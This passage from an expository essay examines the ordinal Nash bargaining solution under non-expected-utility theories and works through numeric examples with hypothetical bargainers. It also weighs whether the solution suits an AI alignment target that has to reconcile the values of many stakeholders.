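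When Ann has two thirds, the same tactic fails. She would accept a risk of up to 11.1 per cent to get three quarters, but Ben would accept up to 13.4 per cent to avoid falling from a third to a quarter. The restated definition also partly answers Volij and Winter's complaint that the probability of a collapse appears nowhere in Nash's model, because it includes that probability as $1 - p$.

### Why this gives Nash's formula under expected utility

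If both people maximise expected utility and each one's utility for disagreement is set at 0, the value of $px$ to person $i$ is $p\,u_i(x)$.

Start with an agreement $y$ that has the largest Nash product, and suppose that the first person would risk breakdown for some other agreement $x$:

$$p\,u_1(x) > u_1(y).$$

Multiply both sides by $u_2(y)$, which is positive. Since no agreement has a larger product than $y$,

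$$p\,u_1(x)\,u_2(y) > u_1(y)\,u_2(y) \ge u_1(x)\,u_2(x).$$

Dividing by $u_1(x)$ gives $p\,u_2(y) > u_2(x)$. The second person would therefore rather insist on $y$ at that risk than accept $x$. The same argument works with the two people swapped, so $y$ is an ordinal Nash solution.

Now suppose that $y$ doesn't have the largest product. Some $x$ then satisfies $u_1(x)\,u_2(x) > u_1(y)\,u_2(y)$, and at least one person prefers $x$ to $y$. Call that person the first. If $y$ is better than disagreement for both, we can rearrange the inequality:

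$$\frac{u_1(y)}{u_1(x)} < \frac{u_2(x)}{u_2(y)}.$$

The left side is below 1, so there is a probability $p$ between the two sides. At that $p$ the first person prefers $px$ to $y$, and the second prefers $x$ to $py$. The first person's threat therefore works, and $y$ is not a solution. (If $y$ leaves someone no better off than disagreement, that person can demand $x$ at almost any risk, and the other will give in once the risk is high enough.)

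The two ratios give the Nash product an interpretation it otherwise lacks. One minus the left side is the largest risk of breakdown that the first person would accept to get $x$ instead of $y$. One minus the right side is the largest risk that the second would accept to keep $y$. An agreement maximises the Nash product when, for every alternative, the person who would lose from the change would accept at least as large a risk to prevent it as the person who would gain would accept to get it.

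### The revised axioms

Rubinstein and colleagues also restate Nash's axioms in terms of preferences. They need three axioms instead of the usual four, because the axiom about rescaling utility functions is unnecessary in a theory without them.

The efficiency axiom is almost the same as Nash's. It requires that no other agreement be better for one person and at least as good for the other.

The symmetry axiom changes more. Nash required equal utilities whenever the graph of utility pairs was symmetric. The new version applies when we can pair up the agreements so that swapping each with its partner exchanges the two people's preferences over lotteries. If Ann bargains with someone just like her, the partner of "60 per cent for Ann" is "40 per cent for Ann". The solution must be its own partner, which here means an even split.

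The largest change is to independence of irrelevant alternatives. Nash's axiom compares two problems with the same preferences but different sets of agreements, and the new one does the reverse. Suppose the union and the employer would settle on 3 per cent, and the union then becomes more afraid of a strike when it considers demanding more than that. It still ranks the possible rises in the same order and is just as willing to defend 3 per cent against lower offers. Under the new axiom, they still settle on 3 per cent, because the union would back fewer demands with a threat and would respond to the employer's threats as before.

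This reasoning works if insisting on the expected agreement is the only reply to a demand. If the employer could answer with a low demand, and both sides then made concessions step by step, the union's new fear might well leave it with a worse agreement.

For expected utility maximisers, only the Nash solution satisfies the three axioms. The proof follows Nash's, except that it makes the problem symmetric by making the bargainers bolder instead of enlarging the set of agreements. Let $y$ be the agreement with the largest product of utilities, and scale the utilities so that $y$ gives each person 1. As in Nash's proof, no agreement has utilities that add up to more than 2. We now replace the bargainers with two bolder ones who rank the agreements in the same way and feel the same about those worse than $y$, but would run larger risks for the better ones. We can make each just bold enough that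 the utilities of every efficient agreement add up to exactly 2. That problem is symmetric, so efficiency and symmetry require $y$. We then restore the bargainers' real preferences, one person at a time. By the third axiom, neither change affects the agreement.

The definition makes sense for any preferences over lotteries, but the axioms are more demanding. According to *The Time-Preference Nash Solution* (Dagan, Volij and Winter, 2001), many interesting alternatives to expected utility lack the properties that the 1992 characterisation relies on.

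### A pie and a bargainer who weights probabilities

Let Ann divide the pie with Carl, who follows Buchak's theory with $r(p) = p^2$. Each person's utility equals their slice, and both get nothing if they disagree. If we put the utilities of sure slices into Nash's formula, the product is $x(1 - x)$, where $x$ is now Ann's slice, so they split the pie evenly.

To apply the restated definition, suppose that they expect Ann to get $x$ and that she demands a larger slice $z$ instead. She is willing to risk breakdown for it if $pz > x$. For Carl, a slice $s$ with probability $p$ is worth $p^2 s$, so he resists if

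$$p^2(1 - x) \ge 1 - z, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p\sqrt{1 - x} \ge \sqrt{1 - z}.$$

The second form is exactly the condition for an expected utility maximiser with square-root utility. When Carl makes the demand, taking square roots has the same effect. The earlier proof therefore applies, and the solution maximises $x\sqrt{1-x}$ or, what comes to the same thing, its square:

$$x^2(1 - x).$$

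As in Ann's bargain with Ben, this is largest at $x = 2/3$, so Carl gets one third.

Carl gets less because he gives more weight to the risk of breakdown. A 1 per cent risk lowers the value of any slice by 1 per cent for Ann, but by about 2 per cent for Carl. If they expect an even split, Ann can demand 60 per cent at a 15 per cent risk of breakdown, because that gamble is worth 0.51 to her and the even split is worth 0.5. If Carl insists on half at the same risk, his gamble is worth only $0.85^2 \times 0.5 \approx 0.36$ to him, so he accepts 40 per cent. Such demands succeed until Ann has twice as much as Carl. A given amount of pie is then twice as large a proportion of his slice as of hers, which offsets his being half as willing to risk breakdown for a given proportion of his slice.

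Dagan and colleagues give the formula for two bargainers who both use powers as weighting functions. If the exponents are $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, the solution maximises

$$x^{1/\alpha_1}(1 - x)^{1/\alpha_2}.$$

Ann's exponent is 1 and Carl's is 2. If they had the same exponent, they would split the pie evenly, however cautious they both were.

Ben values a slice $s$ with probability $p$ at $p\sqrt{s}$, and Carl values it at the square of that number, so they rank all such lotteries in the same way. This is why Carl gets the same third as Ben. They disagree about some other gambles, such as a coin toss between half the pie and all of it. But when the possible agreements are sure slices, the definition does not involve gambles between two of them, so this disagreement cannot affect the result.

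### Cases where utilities gave no clear answer

The restated definition also resolves two problems that depended on the choice of numbers. In one, A and B compete for an indivisible prize, and B's share of the chances could be anything, depending on which scale represented him. If lotteries over the prize count as agreements, and each person treats a gamble whose prize is another gamble as a single lottery, the definition involves only comparisons between larger and smaller chances of the prize, which everybody ranks the same way. The solution is then a fair coin toss whatever weighting function B has, as long as he prefers a larger chance to a smaller one.

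Dana would run a risk of up to 20 per cent to get the risky policy instead of the safe one, because $5p$ exceeds 4 only when $p$ is above 0.8. Eli, who values a probability $p$ of the safe policy at $4p^2$, would run a risk of up to 20.9 per cent to keep it. The safe policy is therefore the solution by a small margin, and it remains the solution if the AI may randomise between the two.

In all these examples, we could reach the same agreement by giving Nash's formula suitable utilities. Suppose a person finds an outcome exactly as good as a lottery that gives the best result with some probability and disagreement otherwise. That probability is the right utility for the outcome. For Carl, a slice $s$ is as good as a $\sqrt{s}$ chance of the whole pie. This was one of the three ways a designer could assign utilities to Eli, and the restated definition gives a reason to choose it, because a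 threat of breakdown creates lotteries of exactly this kind. According to Dagan and colleagues, Grant and Kajii defend the same choice of utilities with "a very compelling argument". It works smoothly here because the weighting function $r$ is a power function, so $r(pq) = r(p)r(q)$ and adding a risk of breakdown lowers the value of every agreement in the same proportion. Other weighting functions lack this property.

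### The case for an even split

Volij and Winter give reasons to take the even split between Ann and Carl seriously, even though it may look like the result of choosing the wrong numbers. They apply Nash's original rule to bargainers who follow Yaari's dual theory, as Carl does. Ann does too, because she cares only about her average slice. Because the pie is divisible, the bargainers can average slices as well as probabilities. If one deal gives Carl 20 per cent and another gives him 60 per cent, the value to him of a sure 40 per cent is exactly the average of the two deals' values. The set of utility pairs is therefore convex, and Nash's proof works.

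Volij and Winter add that efficiency, symmetry and independence of irrelevant alternatives are as reasonable under Yaari's theory as under expected utility. The usual reason for invariance also applies, since only the zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary in Yaari's theory. In the contest for the indivisible prize, an objection to using Buchak's scale was that the evidence for it came from unavailable outcomes. That objection does not apply here, because every slice of the pie is available.

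Dagan and colleagues show that the even split can also be immune to threats if the bargainers threaten delay instead of breakdown. They call an agreement a time-preference Nash outcome if, whenever one person would rather wait for a different agreement than accept this one now, the other would rather wait just as long for this one than accept the different one now. They assume that both people discount the future at the same rate. Waiting then lowers the value of every agreement by the same percentage for Ann and for Carl, and only the even split meets the definition. If Carl had only a third of the pie, he could demand half and threaten a delay that reduced all values by 30 per cent, because half after the delay would be worth 0.35 to him, which is more than a third now. Ann would give in, because half now is worth more to her than two thirds after the delay, which would be worth about 0.47.

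For expected utility maximisers who are equally patient, the two kinds of threat lead to the same agreement. For Ann and Carl, one leads to an even split and the other leaves Carl with a third. To apply the restated solution to people like Carl, we therefore have to decide that a breakdown of the talks is the threat that matters.

### Prediction or fair compromise?

Which solution predicts the outcome of bargaining depends on whether the bargainers fear collapse or delay. Suppose Ann and Carl take turns to make proposals, and after each rejection there is a 1 per cent chance that the talks collapse. Ann should offer Carl just enough that he would accept rather than reject and make the next proposal, and he should do the same for her. These conditions hold when Ann proposes to keep 67.0 per cent and Carl offers her 66.3 per cent. As the chance of collapse shrinks, both proposals approach two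 thirds for Ann. Dagan and colleagues cite a 2001 paper in which Burgos, Grant and Kajii establish this kind of convergence to the ordinal Nash solution in a bargaining game. But if rejection leads to delay rather than a risk of collapse, Volij and Winter find that the outcome agrees with Nash's original rule.

An older model, which economists associate with Frederik Zeuthen and John Hicks, also supports the predictive reading. Each side compares how much risk the two would accept, and the side that would accept less makes the next concession. Dias and Vetschera (2019), in *Outside options and confidence in Zeuthen-Hicks bargaining*, describe the model as a link between the parties' behaviour and Nash's axioms, because the process ends at the Nash solution. These models show that the solution is a coherent forecast for people who know each other's preferences and make only threats they would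 carry out, but they are not evidence that real negotiators behave this way.

Bastianello and LiCalzi instead read the product as advice to a mediator. Each bargainer has a private threshold, the least attractive agreement he would accept, and the mediator can only guess what it is. If she thinks the two thresholds are independent, the chance that both bargainers accept her proposal is the product of the chances that each does. Maximising the product therefore maximises her chance of success, and she can explain this to the parties. This reading doesn't require the bargainers to have preferences over lotteries. But a proposal that is likely to succeed may still be unfair. If she thinks that Ann would accept a slice $s$ with probability $s$ and that Carl, who is easier to satisfy, would accept it with probability $\sqrt{s}$, her best proposal again leaves Carl with a third.

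*Fair Bargains* argues that there are very strong reasons to interpret the Nash solution as an expression of fairness. Its argument relies on a test due to Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen rather than on Nash's axioms. Under this test, one agreement dominates another if it is better for both people, or would be if they traded places in it. Gains of 3 and 8 dominate gains of 7 and 2, since trading places turns the first pair into 8 and 3. The test compares one person's gains with the other's, so its result can depend on the units of utility. According to *Fair Bargains*, only the Nash solution satisfies the test and is also unaffected by the choice of units.

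A short calculation shows why. Compare gains of $(a, b)$ with gains of $(c, d)$, and multiply the second person's utilities by $k$. After the people trade places, the first agreement dominates if

$$kb > c \quad\text{and}\quad a > kd.$$

Some $k$ satisfies both conditions exactly when $ab > cd$. An agreement with the largest Nash product is therefore not dominated under any choice of units, and any other agreement is dominated under some choice of units.

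This is a good argument for the product when people maximise expected utility, but it removes only the arbitrariness of units. The argument favours the even split if we measure Carl's gains by his slice, and favours giving him a third if we measure them by the square root of his slice. So it gives no reason to prefer the restated solution when the two solutions disagree. Trockel (2005) says that maximising Nash's product might express a social planner's preferences over pairs of utilities, and that any fairness in the solution must be hidden in those preferences. In Carl's case, the planner must also decide how to measure his gains.

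The best reason to see immunity to threats as fair is that both sides have to pass the same test. If Carl complains about his third, Ann can reply that whatever risk he would run to get more, she would run to keep what she has. Neither has to compare her happiness with his or accept an outsider's view of what they deserve. This reply seems reasonable in the contest for the indivisible prize, where the test leads to a fair coin toss.

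It is much less convincing for the pie. Carl values each piece of pie as much as Ann does and has the same fallback, so he gets a smaller slice only because he is more averse to risking everything. That explains why he would give in to a threat, but not why he should get less when nobody is threatening him. A robber can also exploit a victim's caution, and we do not think that makes the result fair.

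Lloyd's proposal needs a compromise that stakeholders have reason to accept, not just a forecast. If powerful stakeholders could abandon the talks, a designer would have a practical reason to choose an agreement that they could not upset by threatening to leave. But if the bargain takes place only in the designer's calculations, no stakeholder can make the talks break down, and the designer would be giving Carl a smaller share because of how he would respond to a threat that nobody can make.

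## When the restated solution exists, and how risk attitudes shift the outcome

Carl's bargain with Ann was easy to solve because his weighting function is a power, $r(p) = p^2$. With other weighting functions, the ordinal Nash solution need not maximise any product, and sometimes it does not exist.

### Which preferences have a product formula

The proof that the ordinal solution maximises the Nash product uses expected utility only to assume that $px$, which gives agreement $x$ with probability $p$ and disagreement otherwise, is worth $p$ times as much as $x$ for certain. Grant and Kajii extend the analysis to people whose preferences have what they call a disagreement linear representation. This means that we can assign each agreement $x$ a value $v(x)$ such that $px$ has the value $p\,v(x)$. The proof then works with $v$ in place of utility, and the solution maximises $v_1(x)\,v_2(x)$.

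Which of Buchak's followers qualify? Suppose one of them finds $x$ as good as a chance $q$ of $y$, so that $u(x) = r(q)u(y)$. If we add the same risk of breakdown to both, the first is worth $r(p)r(q)u(y)$ and the second $r(pq)u(y)$. They are still equally good only if

$$r(pq) = r(p)\,r(q).$$

The only continuous weighting functions that satisfy this for all $p$ and $q$ are the power functions $r(p) = p^\alpha$. The correct number to assign to an agreement $x$ is then $u(x)^{1/\alpha}$, which for Carl is the square root of his slice.

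The conditions that Rubinstein, Safra and Thomson imposed in 1992 seem to be stricter. Grant and Kajii contend that these conditions essentially exclude every rank-dependent or betweenness theory that can explain the choice paradoxes. Buchak's and Yaari's theories are rank-dependent, and weighted-linear utility satisfies betweenness. If Grant and Kajii are right, the conditions must require more than $r(pq) = r(p)r(q)$, because $r(p) = p^2$ satisfies that equation and produces both Allais choices.

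Even Grant and Kajii's wider class excludes preferences that show the common ratio effect. If winning nothing is the disagreement point and someone in the class prefers a sure $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, then $v(3000) > 0.8\,v(4000)$. Dividing both sides by four shows that she must also prefer a 25 per cent chance of $3,000 to a 20 per cent chance of $4,000. Anyone who reverses her choice in the second pair therefore has no such $v$.

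Followers of weighted-linear utility don't qualify either, unless they are expected utility maximisers in disguise. Give disagreement utility 0 and weight 1. The value of $px$ is then

$$\frac{p\,w(x)u(x)}{p\,w(x) + 1 - p}.$$

Added risks preserve every tie only if $(w(x)-1)/(w(x)u(x))$ is the same for all agreements. But then the person ranks all lotteries by the average of $w(x)u(x)$, which is expected utility with a different utility function.

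Under the maxmin rule for unknown probabilities, adding a 10 per cent risk of disagreement lowers an agreement's minimum expected utility by exactly 10 per cent, as long as disagreement yields the same outcome in every state. The solution therefore maximises the product of the bargainers' minimum expected utilities, and compactness guarantees that it exists.

The definition also applies to people who have no suitable $v$, but some of the results are harsh. Someone who judges every gamble by its worst outcome would never risk a breakdown, so if she bargains with Ann, the only solution gives Ann the whole pie. If both bargainers judge gambles this way, neither ever makes a threat, so every division that uses up the pie is a solution. A stakeholder who gives absolute priority to avoiding deaths does as badly as Ann's opponent if a breakdown would cause a death that every agreement would prevent.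 She would concede any amount of money rather than accept that risk.

Incomplete preferences have a similar effect. Suppose two utility functions, the slice itself and its square root, represent a bargainer's preferences over slices. She makes a threat only if doing so gives her higher expected utility under both functions, and she resists one only if resisting does. The square root is the more cautious function, so its condition is harder to meet in each case. Against Ann she therefore gets one third of the pie, as if the square root were her only utility function.

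### Boldness

We can find the condition that a solution must meet by looking at very small demands. Suppose two people expect an agreement with utilities $u_1$ and $u_2$ on Buchak's scale, with disagreement at 0. A slight change would raise the first person's utility by $a$ and lower the second's by $b$. Near $p = 1$, a small risk $\varepsilon$ of breakdown multiplies the value of a sure agreement by

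$$r(1-\varepsilon) \approx 1 - k\varepsilon,$$

where $k$ is the slope of $r$ at 1. The first person would run the risk to get the change if $\varepsilon$ is below $a/(k_1u_1)$. The second would run it to prevent the change if $\varepsilon$ is below $b/(k_2u_2)$. If neither can extract a small concession from the other, these two limits must be equal:

$$\frac{a}{k_1u_1} = \frac{b}{k_2u_2}.$$

This is also the condition for a maximum of

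$$u_1^{1/k_1}\,u_2^{1/k_2}.$$

So each bargainer's utility gets the exponent $1/k$, where $k = 1$ for an expected utility maximiser and $k = 2$ for Carl. The condition depends on the weighting function only through $k$, which measures how heavily a bargainer weighs a small risk of losing everything. Her attitude to even chances or long shots makes no difference.

These exponents apply to sure agreements. If the agreement is a chance $q$ of an indivisible prize, the slope $r'(q)$ affects the value of a slightly larger chance and the loss from a slight risk equally, so it cancels out. The solution is again a fair coin toss.

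Burgos, Grant and Kajii, in *Bargaining and boldness* (2002), call a person's willingness to risk disagreement for a marginal improvement her marginal boldness. In the formula above it is the improvement $a$ divided by $k_1u_1$. They study a game in which the bargainers take turns to make offers and the talks may collapse after a rejection. If preferences are smooth, then as the risk of collapse shrinks to nothing, the outcome approaches one at which everyone is equally marginally bold. Any ordinal Nash solution has this property, but an outcome can have the property without being a solution. For risk-averse bargainers with rank-dependent preferences, exactly one outcome has it, and that outcome maximises a weighted Nash product. The weights depend on how much each bargainer values certainty at the margin, which is what $k$ measures. (Burgos and colleagues published a four-page corrigendum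 later that year, so anyone relying on the exact theorem should read both.)

A bargainer may not keep the same attitude to risk throughout such a game. Suppose she has $r(p) = p/(2-p)$ and each round carries a 50 per cent risk of collapse. At the start, she divides the value of a deal by 3 for the first round's risk and by only about a further 2.3 for the second's. If the talks survive the first round and she evaluates the deal afresh, she divides by 3 for the next round, so she may no longer want to follow her plan. Volij and Winter point out that this problem is absent only when $r$ is a power function. In *A Remark on Bargaining and Non-Expected Utility*, Volij (2002) finds that dynamically consistent bargainers behave in this game in a way that is indistinguishable from expected utility maximisers.

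### Equal boldness without a solution

Fay and Gus are two more bargainers who follow Buchak's theory and value pie in proportion to its size. Their weighting functions have the same slope at 1 as Carl's but differ elsewhere:

| Bargainer | $r(p)$ | Slope at 1 | Value left after a 1% risk | Value left after a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carl | $p^2$ | 2 | 98% | 25% |
| Fay | $p/(2-p)$ | 2 | 98% | 33% |
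| Gus | $0.9p + 0.1p^{11}$ | 2 | 98% | 45% |

Gus dislikes giving up certainty, but once some risk is unavoidable he is nearly an expected utility maximiser. If any of the three bargains with Ann, the two are equally bold only if Ann gets two thirds of the pie.

Unlike Carl's third, Gus's third is not a solution. Suppose Gus demands 45 per cent at an 18 per cent risk of breakdown. The gamble is worth $r(0.82) \times 0.45 \approx 0.337$ to him, slightly more than his third. Ann gives in, because insisting on two thirds at the same risk is worth 0.547 to her and giving in gets her 0.55. At any other division, one of them can extract a small concession because they are not equally bold. So Ann and Gus have no ordinal Nash solution.

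Allowing lotteries would not give Ann and Gus a solution. Volij and Winter prove that when two followers of Yaari's theory are risk-averse, at least one of them strictly, every efficient agreement divides the pie without a lottery. Ann and Gus meet these conditions, since Ann counts as the limiting case of risk aversion. Because a solution must be efficient, lotteries add no new candidates, and Gus can still make the demand that ruled out the earlier one.

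For this kind of problem we can write out the exact condition. Let Ann bargain with someone whose $r$ is convex with slope $k$ at 1, so that Ann's equally bold share is $k/(k+1)$. Convexity ensures that the other person can resist all of Ann's demands. If he demands a change that would leave Ann with a fraction $p$ of her present share, she gives in whenever the chance of agreement is below $p$. His demand therefore fails only if he would not want to make it at that probability, which requires

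$$r(p) \le \frac{1}{1 + k(1-p)}.$$

Carl and Fay satisfy this condition for every $p$. Gus doesn't, because at $p = 0.82$ the right side is 0.735 and his $r(p)$ is 0.749.

A function can also be infinitely steep at 1, as $r(p) = 1 - \sqrt{1-p}$ is. For a bargainer with this function, a 1 per cent risk takes 10 per cent off the value of a sure slice. No division is immune to threats here either. Ann can push him below any positive share, because he always gives in to small enough demands. But if he has nothing, he will run almost any risk for a sliver of pie, and Ann would rather hand it over than risk everything she has.

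Fay passes the test on the pie, but she can fail it elsewhere. She shows the common ratio effect, since she values an 80 per cent chance of $4,000 at $2,667 but a 20 per cent chance of it at $444, compared with $429 for a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. Suppose that she and Ann can choose only among three agreements and cannot randomise:

| Agreement | Value to Ann | Value to Fay |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 42 | 100 |
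| Middle | 65 | 50 |
| High | 100 | 25 |

If they expect Low, Ann can demand Middle at a 34 per cent risk of breakdown. That gamble is worth 42.9 to her, compared with 42 from Low, and Fay gives in because insisting on Low is worth only 49.3 to her, less than accepting Middle. If they expect Middle, Ann can demand High at the same risk, and Fay again gives in. If they expect High, Fay can demand Low at a 59 per cent risk. She values this gamble at 25.8, more than she values High, and Ann gives in because she prefers a sure 42 to a 41 per cent chance of 100. Every agreement therefore loses to another, which cannot happen with two expected utility maximisers because one of the three agreements always has a Nash product at least as large as the others.

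*Existence and uniqueness of ordinal Nash outcomes* (Hanany and Safra, 2000) constructs "induced utilities" to give necessary and sufficient conditions for a solution to exist and to be unique. For people who apply decision weights to probabilities, *The Nash bargaining solution for decision weight utility functions* (Houba, Tieman and Brinksma, 1998) offers a simpler derivation of the solution, with its own conditions for existence and uniqueness.

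A designer wants a rule that still gives an answer if some policies turn out to be infeasible. Hanany (2007), in *Appeals immune bargaining solution with variable alternative sets*, studies a version of the solution across different sets of agreements. He states necessary and sufficient conditions on pairs of preferences for the rule to be well-defined and for axioms to single it out. The conditions apply to the pair rather than to each person separately, which makes sense because the boldness test compares how two people respond to the same risk. For example, two bargainers who both have Fay's preferences would always split a pie evenly, whereas her bargain with Ann depends on the difference between their weighting functions.

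### When a bargainer becomes more cautious

In the classical result under expected utility, a bargainer who becomes more risk-averse helps his opponent. Volij and Winter credit one version to Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler, who proved it in 1981 for two risk-averse people.

Volij and Winter also note that the result can fail if agreements involve lotteries, as Roth and Rothblum (1982) show in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*. Suppose that Ann and Ben can start a venture that uses up Ben's only dollar. Its proceeds go to one of them by lot, and are worth four dollars if Ben wins. They bargain over Ben's chance of winning, $q$. Without a deal, Ben keeps his dollar and Ann gets nothing. If Ben's utility is proportional to money, his dollar is worth a quarter of the prize, and the Nash product is

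$$(1-q)(q - 0.25).$$

If Ben's utility is linear in money, the Nash product is largest when he wins with probability 62.5 per cent. If his utility is the square root of money, the dollar he has without a deal is worth half as much to him as the prize, and his chance rises to 75 per cent. Ben's caution reduces Ann's chance by a third, from 37.5 to 25 per cent, because the deal could leave him worse off than no deal and she has to compensate him for that risk.

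If two expected utility maximisers are both risk-loving, meaning they prefer gambles to sure amounts, the efficient way to divide a pie is to let one of them win all of it. The Nash solution is then a fair coin toss for the whole pie, however much either of them loves risk.

The effect of greater risk aversion is less settled under theories other than expected utility. *Bargaining Solutions Without The Expected Utility Hypothesis* (Safra and Zilcha, 1993) considers a wide family of non-expected-utility preferences. According to Volij and Winter, it finds no general effect and gives an example in which a bargainer's greater risk aversion hurts the opponent.

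Volij and Winter get definite results by considering only Yaari's theory. They define one person as more risk-averse than another if the first person's weighting function is a convex transformation of the second's. When both bargainers are risk-averse, Nash's formula splits the pie evenly, and further caution doesn't change the split. When both are risk-loving, a person who becomes more cautious but still loves risk gets more, which reverses the classical result. For example, if both have $r(p) = \sqrt{p}$, each gets an even chance of the whole pie. If one of them changes to the more risk-loving $r(p) = p^{1/4}$, his chance falls to one third. Because he now values any given chance more highly, the formula shifts some of his chance to his opponent.

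This result depends on the scale. The ordinal solution for the same two people remains a fair coin toss. It also reverses Volij and Winter's other result. When two risk-averse followers of Yaari's theory divide a pie, the more cautious one has a larger $k$, and so gets less if an ordinal solution exists. The table gives the effect of greater caution on a bargainer's own share or chance of the pie when lotteries are allowed:

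| Bargainers | Nash's formula, on the theory's own scale | Ordinal Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, both risk-averse | smaller | smaller |
| Expected utility, both risk-loving | no effect | no effect |
| Yaari's theory, both risk-averse | no effect | smaller |
| Yaari's theory, both risk-loving | larger | no effect |

On the ordinal solution, followers of Yaari's theory respond to greater caution in the same way as expected utility maximisers.

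Volij and Winter trace the disagreement to what a threat puts at stake. In the ordinal Nash solution, a threat lowers the probability of a deal, while in the dual version they define, it shrinks the payments. An agreement passes the dual test if, whenever one person prefers a given fraction of an alternative deal to all of this agreement, the other person prefers the same fraction of this agreement to all of the alternative. For followers of Yaari's theory, this dual solution always maximises Nash's formula on their own scale. If Ann threatened Carl with the certain loss of a tenth of the pie, rather than a one-in-ten chance of losing it all, his aversion to risk would give her no advantage.

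Someone can be cautious in both ways at once. Let a bargainer's utility be his slice raised to the power $\gamma$, and let $k$ be the slope of his weighting function at 1. Against Ann, his equally bold share is

$$\frac{\gamma}{\gamma + k}.$$

A bargainer with both Ben's square-root utility and Carl's probability weighting $p^2$ gets only a fifth. Both kinds of caution reduce his share here, but that need not be true under other rules. In *The effect of decision weights in bargaining problems*, Köbberling and Peters (2003) show that the two can have opposite effects under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In a large class of problems, a player gains if the opponent's utility function becomes more risk-averse, or if the opponent's probability weighting becomes less risk-averse. They report no regular pattern for the Nash solution.

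The ordinal solution also gives people a reason to misreport their attitudes. Carl would get half of the pie if he persuaded the designer that he maximises expected utility. In *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, Osborne analyses a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in without knowing the other's preferences. He finds that a person may instead want to seem more risk-averse than he is, and that a change in one person's risk aversion can leave the opponent worse off, contrary to the classical result.

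There is little experimental evidence on whether risk aversion helps or hurts a bargainer. Volij and Winter cite 1988 experiments by Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker, which gave mild support to the view that it is a disadvantage. The participants faced a strict deadline, after which they got the disagreement outcome. As Volij and Winter observe, this resembles a risk of breakdown, and under that kind of risk expected utility and Yaari's theory both predict that more risk-averse bargainers do worse. The experiments therefore don't help decide between the two theories.

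### More than two bargainers

An alignment target has to reconcile many stakeholders, and the result by Burgos and colleagues comes closest to covering them. Their game allows any number of bargainers, and for risk-averse people with rank-dependent preferences, its limit maximises a product in which more cautious people have smaller exponents. If Ann, Carl and Fay divide a pie, the exponents are 1, 1/2 and 1/2, so Ann gets half and the other two get a quarter each.

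The definition in terms of threats is harder to extend to three bargainers, even if they are identical expected utility maximisers. Suppose that each has utility equal to her slice and expects a third of the pie. One of them demands 40 per cent, leaving 30 per cent for each of the others, at a 13 per cent risk of breakdown. Her gamble is worth 0.348, which is more than a third. Each of the others gets 0.30 by giving in and 0.29 by insisting on a third, so both give in. Because the loss is spread over two people, neither has enough reason to resist. The equal split therefore fails the test, and so does any other division, since whoever has the smallest share can make a small demand of this kind.

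One remedy is to consider only exchanges between two people, with everyone else's share fixed. If the first person had to take the extra 6.7 per cent from just one of the others, the person losing it would resist, and the equal split would survive. For small exchanges, this test leads to equal boldness between every pair. But it works only if the agreement can be adjusted for two people at a time, as the division of a pie can. An AI's policy on animal research or free speech usually affects everybody at once. Suppose a new policy would give one stakeholder 20 per cent more than the current policy does, and two others 10 per cent less. The Nash product would fall, since $1.2 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.972$. Yet the first stakeholder would accept a 16 per cent risk of breakdown to get the new policy, and neither of the others would accept more than 10 per cent to stop it.

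*The ordinal Nash social welfare function* ranks social states directly instead of looking for one that survives threats. It measures each person's position by the probability at which she finds a lottery between one state and the worst state as good as getting another state for certain. This gives the Nash product a meaning for a whole society without requiring expected utility. However, the method assumes that the same state is worst for everyone, and stakeholders who disagree deeply about values may well disagree about that. The ranking is also complete and transitive only under further conditions on people's preferences, which have to exclude cycles like Ann and Fay's.

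None of these results guarantees a unique answer for all the people a designer would have to include. The uniqueness result of Burgos and colleagues assumes that every bargainer is risk-averse and has rank-dependent preferences, which excludes anyone whose weighting function makes her eager for long shots. Their broader result about equal boldness assumes smooth preferences, so it does not cover someone who judges gambles by their worst outcome. No one has proved that an equally bold outcome for a large group would be immune to threats, and the equally bold outcome for Ann and Gus is not.

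## Bargaining solutions that do not use von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities

The ordinal Nash solution depends on how stakeholders rank lotteries between an agreement and disagreement, and it does not exist for some pairs of stakeholders, such as Ann and Gus. Other bargaining rules use different information about stakeholders, so they differ in which decision theories stakeholders can follow for the rule to apply.

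### Rules that use only rankings

A rule based only on how each person ranks the agreements would avoid the problem of the utility scale. Such a rule, which economists call ordinally invariant, would select the same agreement whichever numbers represented the rankings. For example, replacing someone's positive utilities with their squares would make no difference.

For two bargainers, Shapley's 1969 result excludes every acceptable rule of this kind that works from utility pairs alone. To see why, suppose two people are dividing a pie and each person's utility is the size of their slice, with disagreement at $(0,0)$. The feasible pairs are those that add up to at most 1. Now replace the first person's utility $x$ with $x^2$ and the second person's utility $y$ with $1-(1-y)^2$. Both changes preserve each person's ranking of agreements. When the slices use up the pie, $1-y=x$, so the new utilities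 also add up to 1. The set of feasible pairs is therefore unchanged, and a rule that depends only on this set must select the same pair.

Suppose that pair is $(0.5, 0.5)$. It means an even split in the old numbers but gives the first person 71 per cent of the pie in the new ones, so the rule has changed the agreement although nobody's ranking changed. To avoid this, the rule must select one of the only four pairs that the relabelling leaves in place: $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. The first is disagreement, the next two give one person everything, and the last is infeasible. Safra and Samet (2004), in *An ordinal solution to bargaining problems with many players*, explain that Shapley's proof leaves only these four ordinal solutions for two people.

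This obstacle does not arise with three people. Shapley found a solution that is ordinally invariant, efficient and symmetric, now called the Shapley–Shubik solution. To compute it, we start from the disagreement point and find three numbers, one for each person, such that if any one person goes back to her disagreement level while the other two keep their numbers, the result is an efficient agreement. For a pie of size 1, any two of the numbers must add up to 1, so each is a half. Three halves are more than the pie, so we repeat the step with a half each as the new starting point. If one person has a half, the other two must share the remaining half, which gives a quarter each. The next steps give 0.375 and 0.3125, and the sequence approaches a third each.

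Each step depends only on which agreements are efficient. If we square the numbers that represent the third person's slices, her first two become 0.25 and 0.0625, which still represent a half and a quarter of the pie. The same procedure fails for two people because it goes from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ and back to $(0,0)$.

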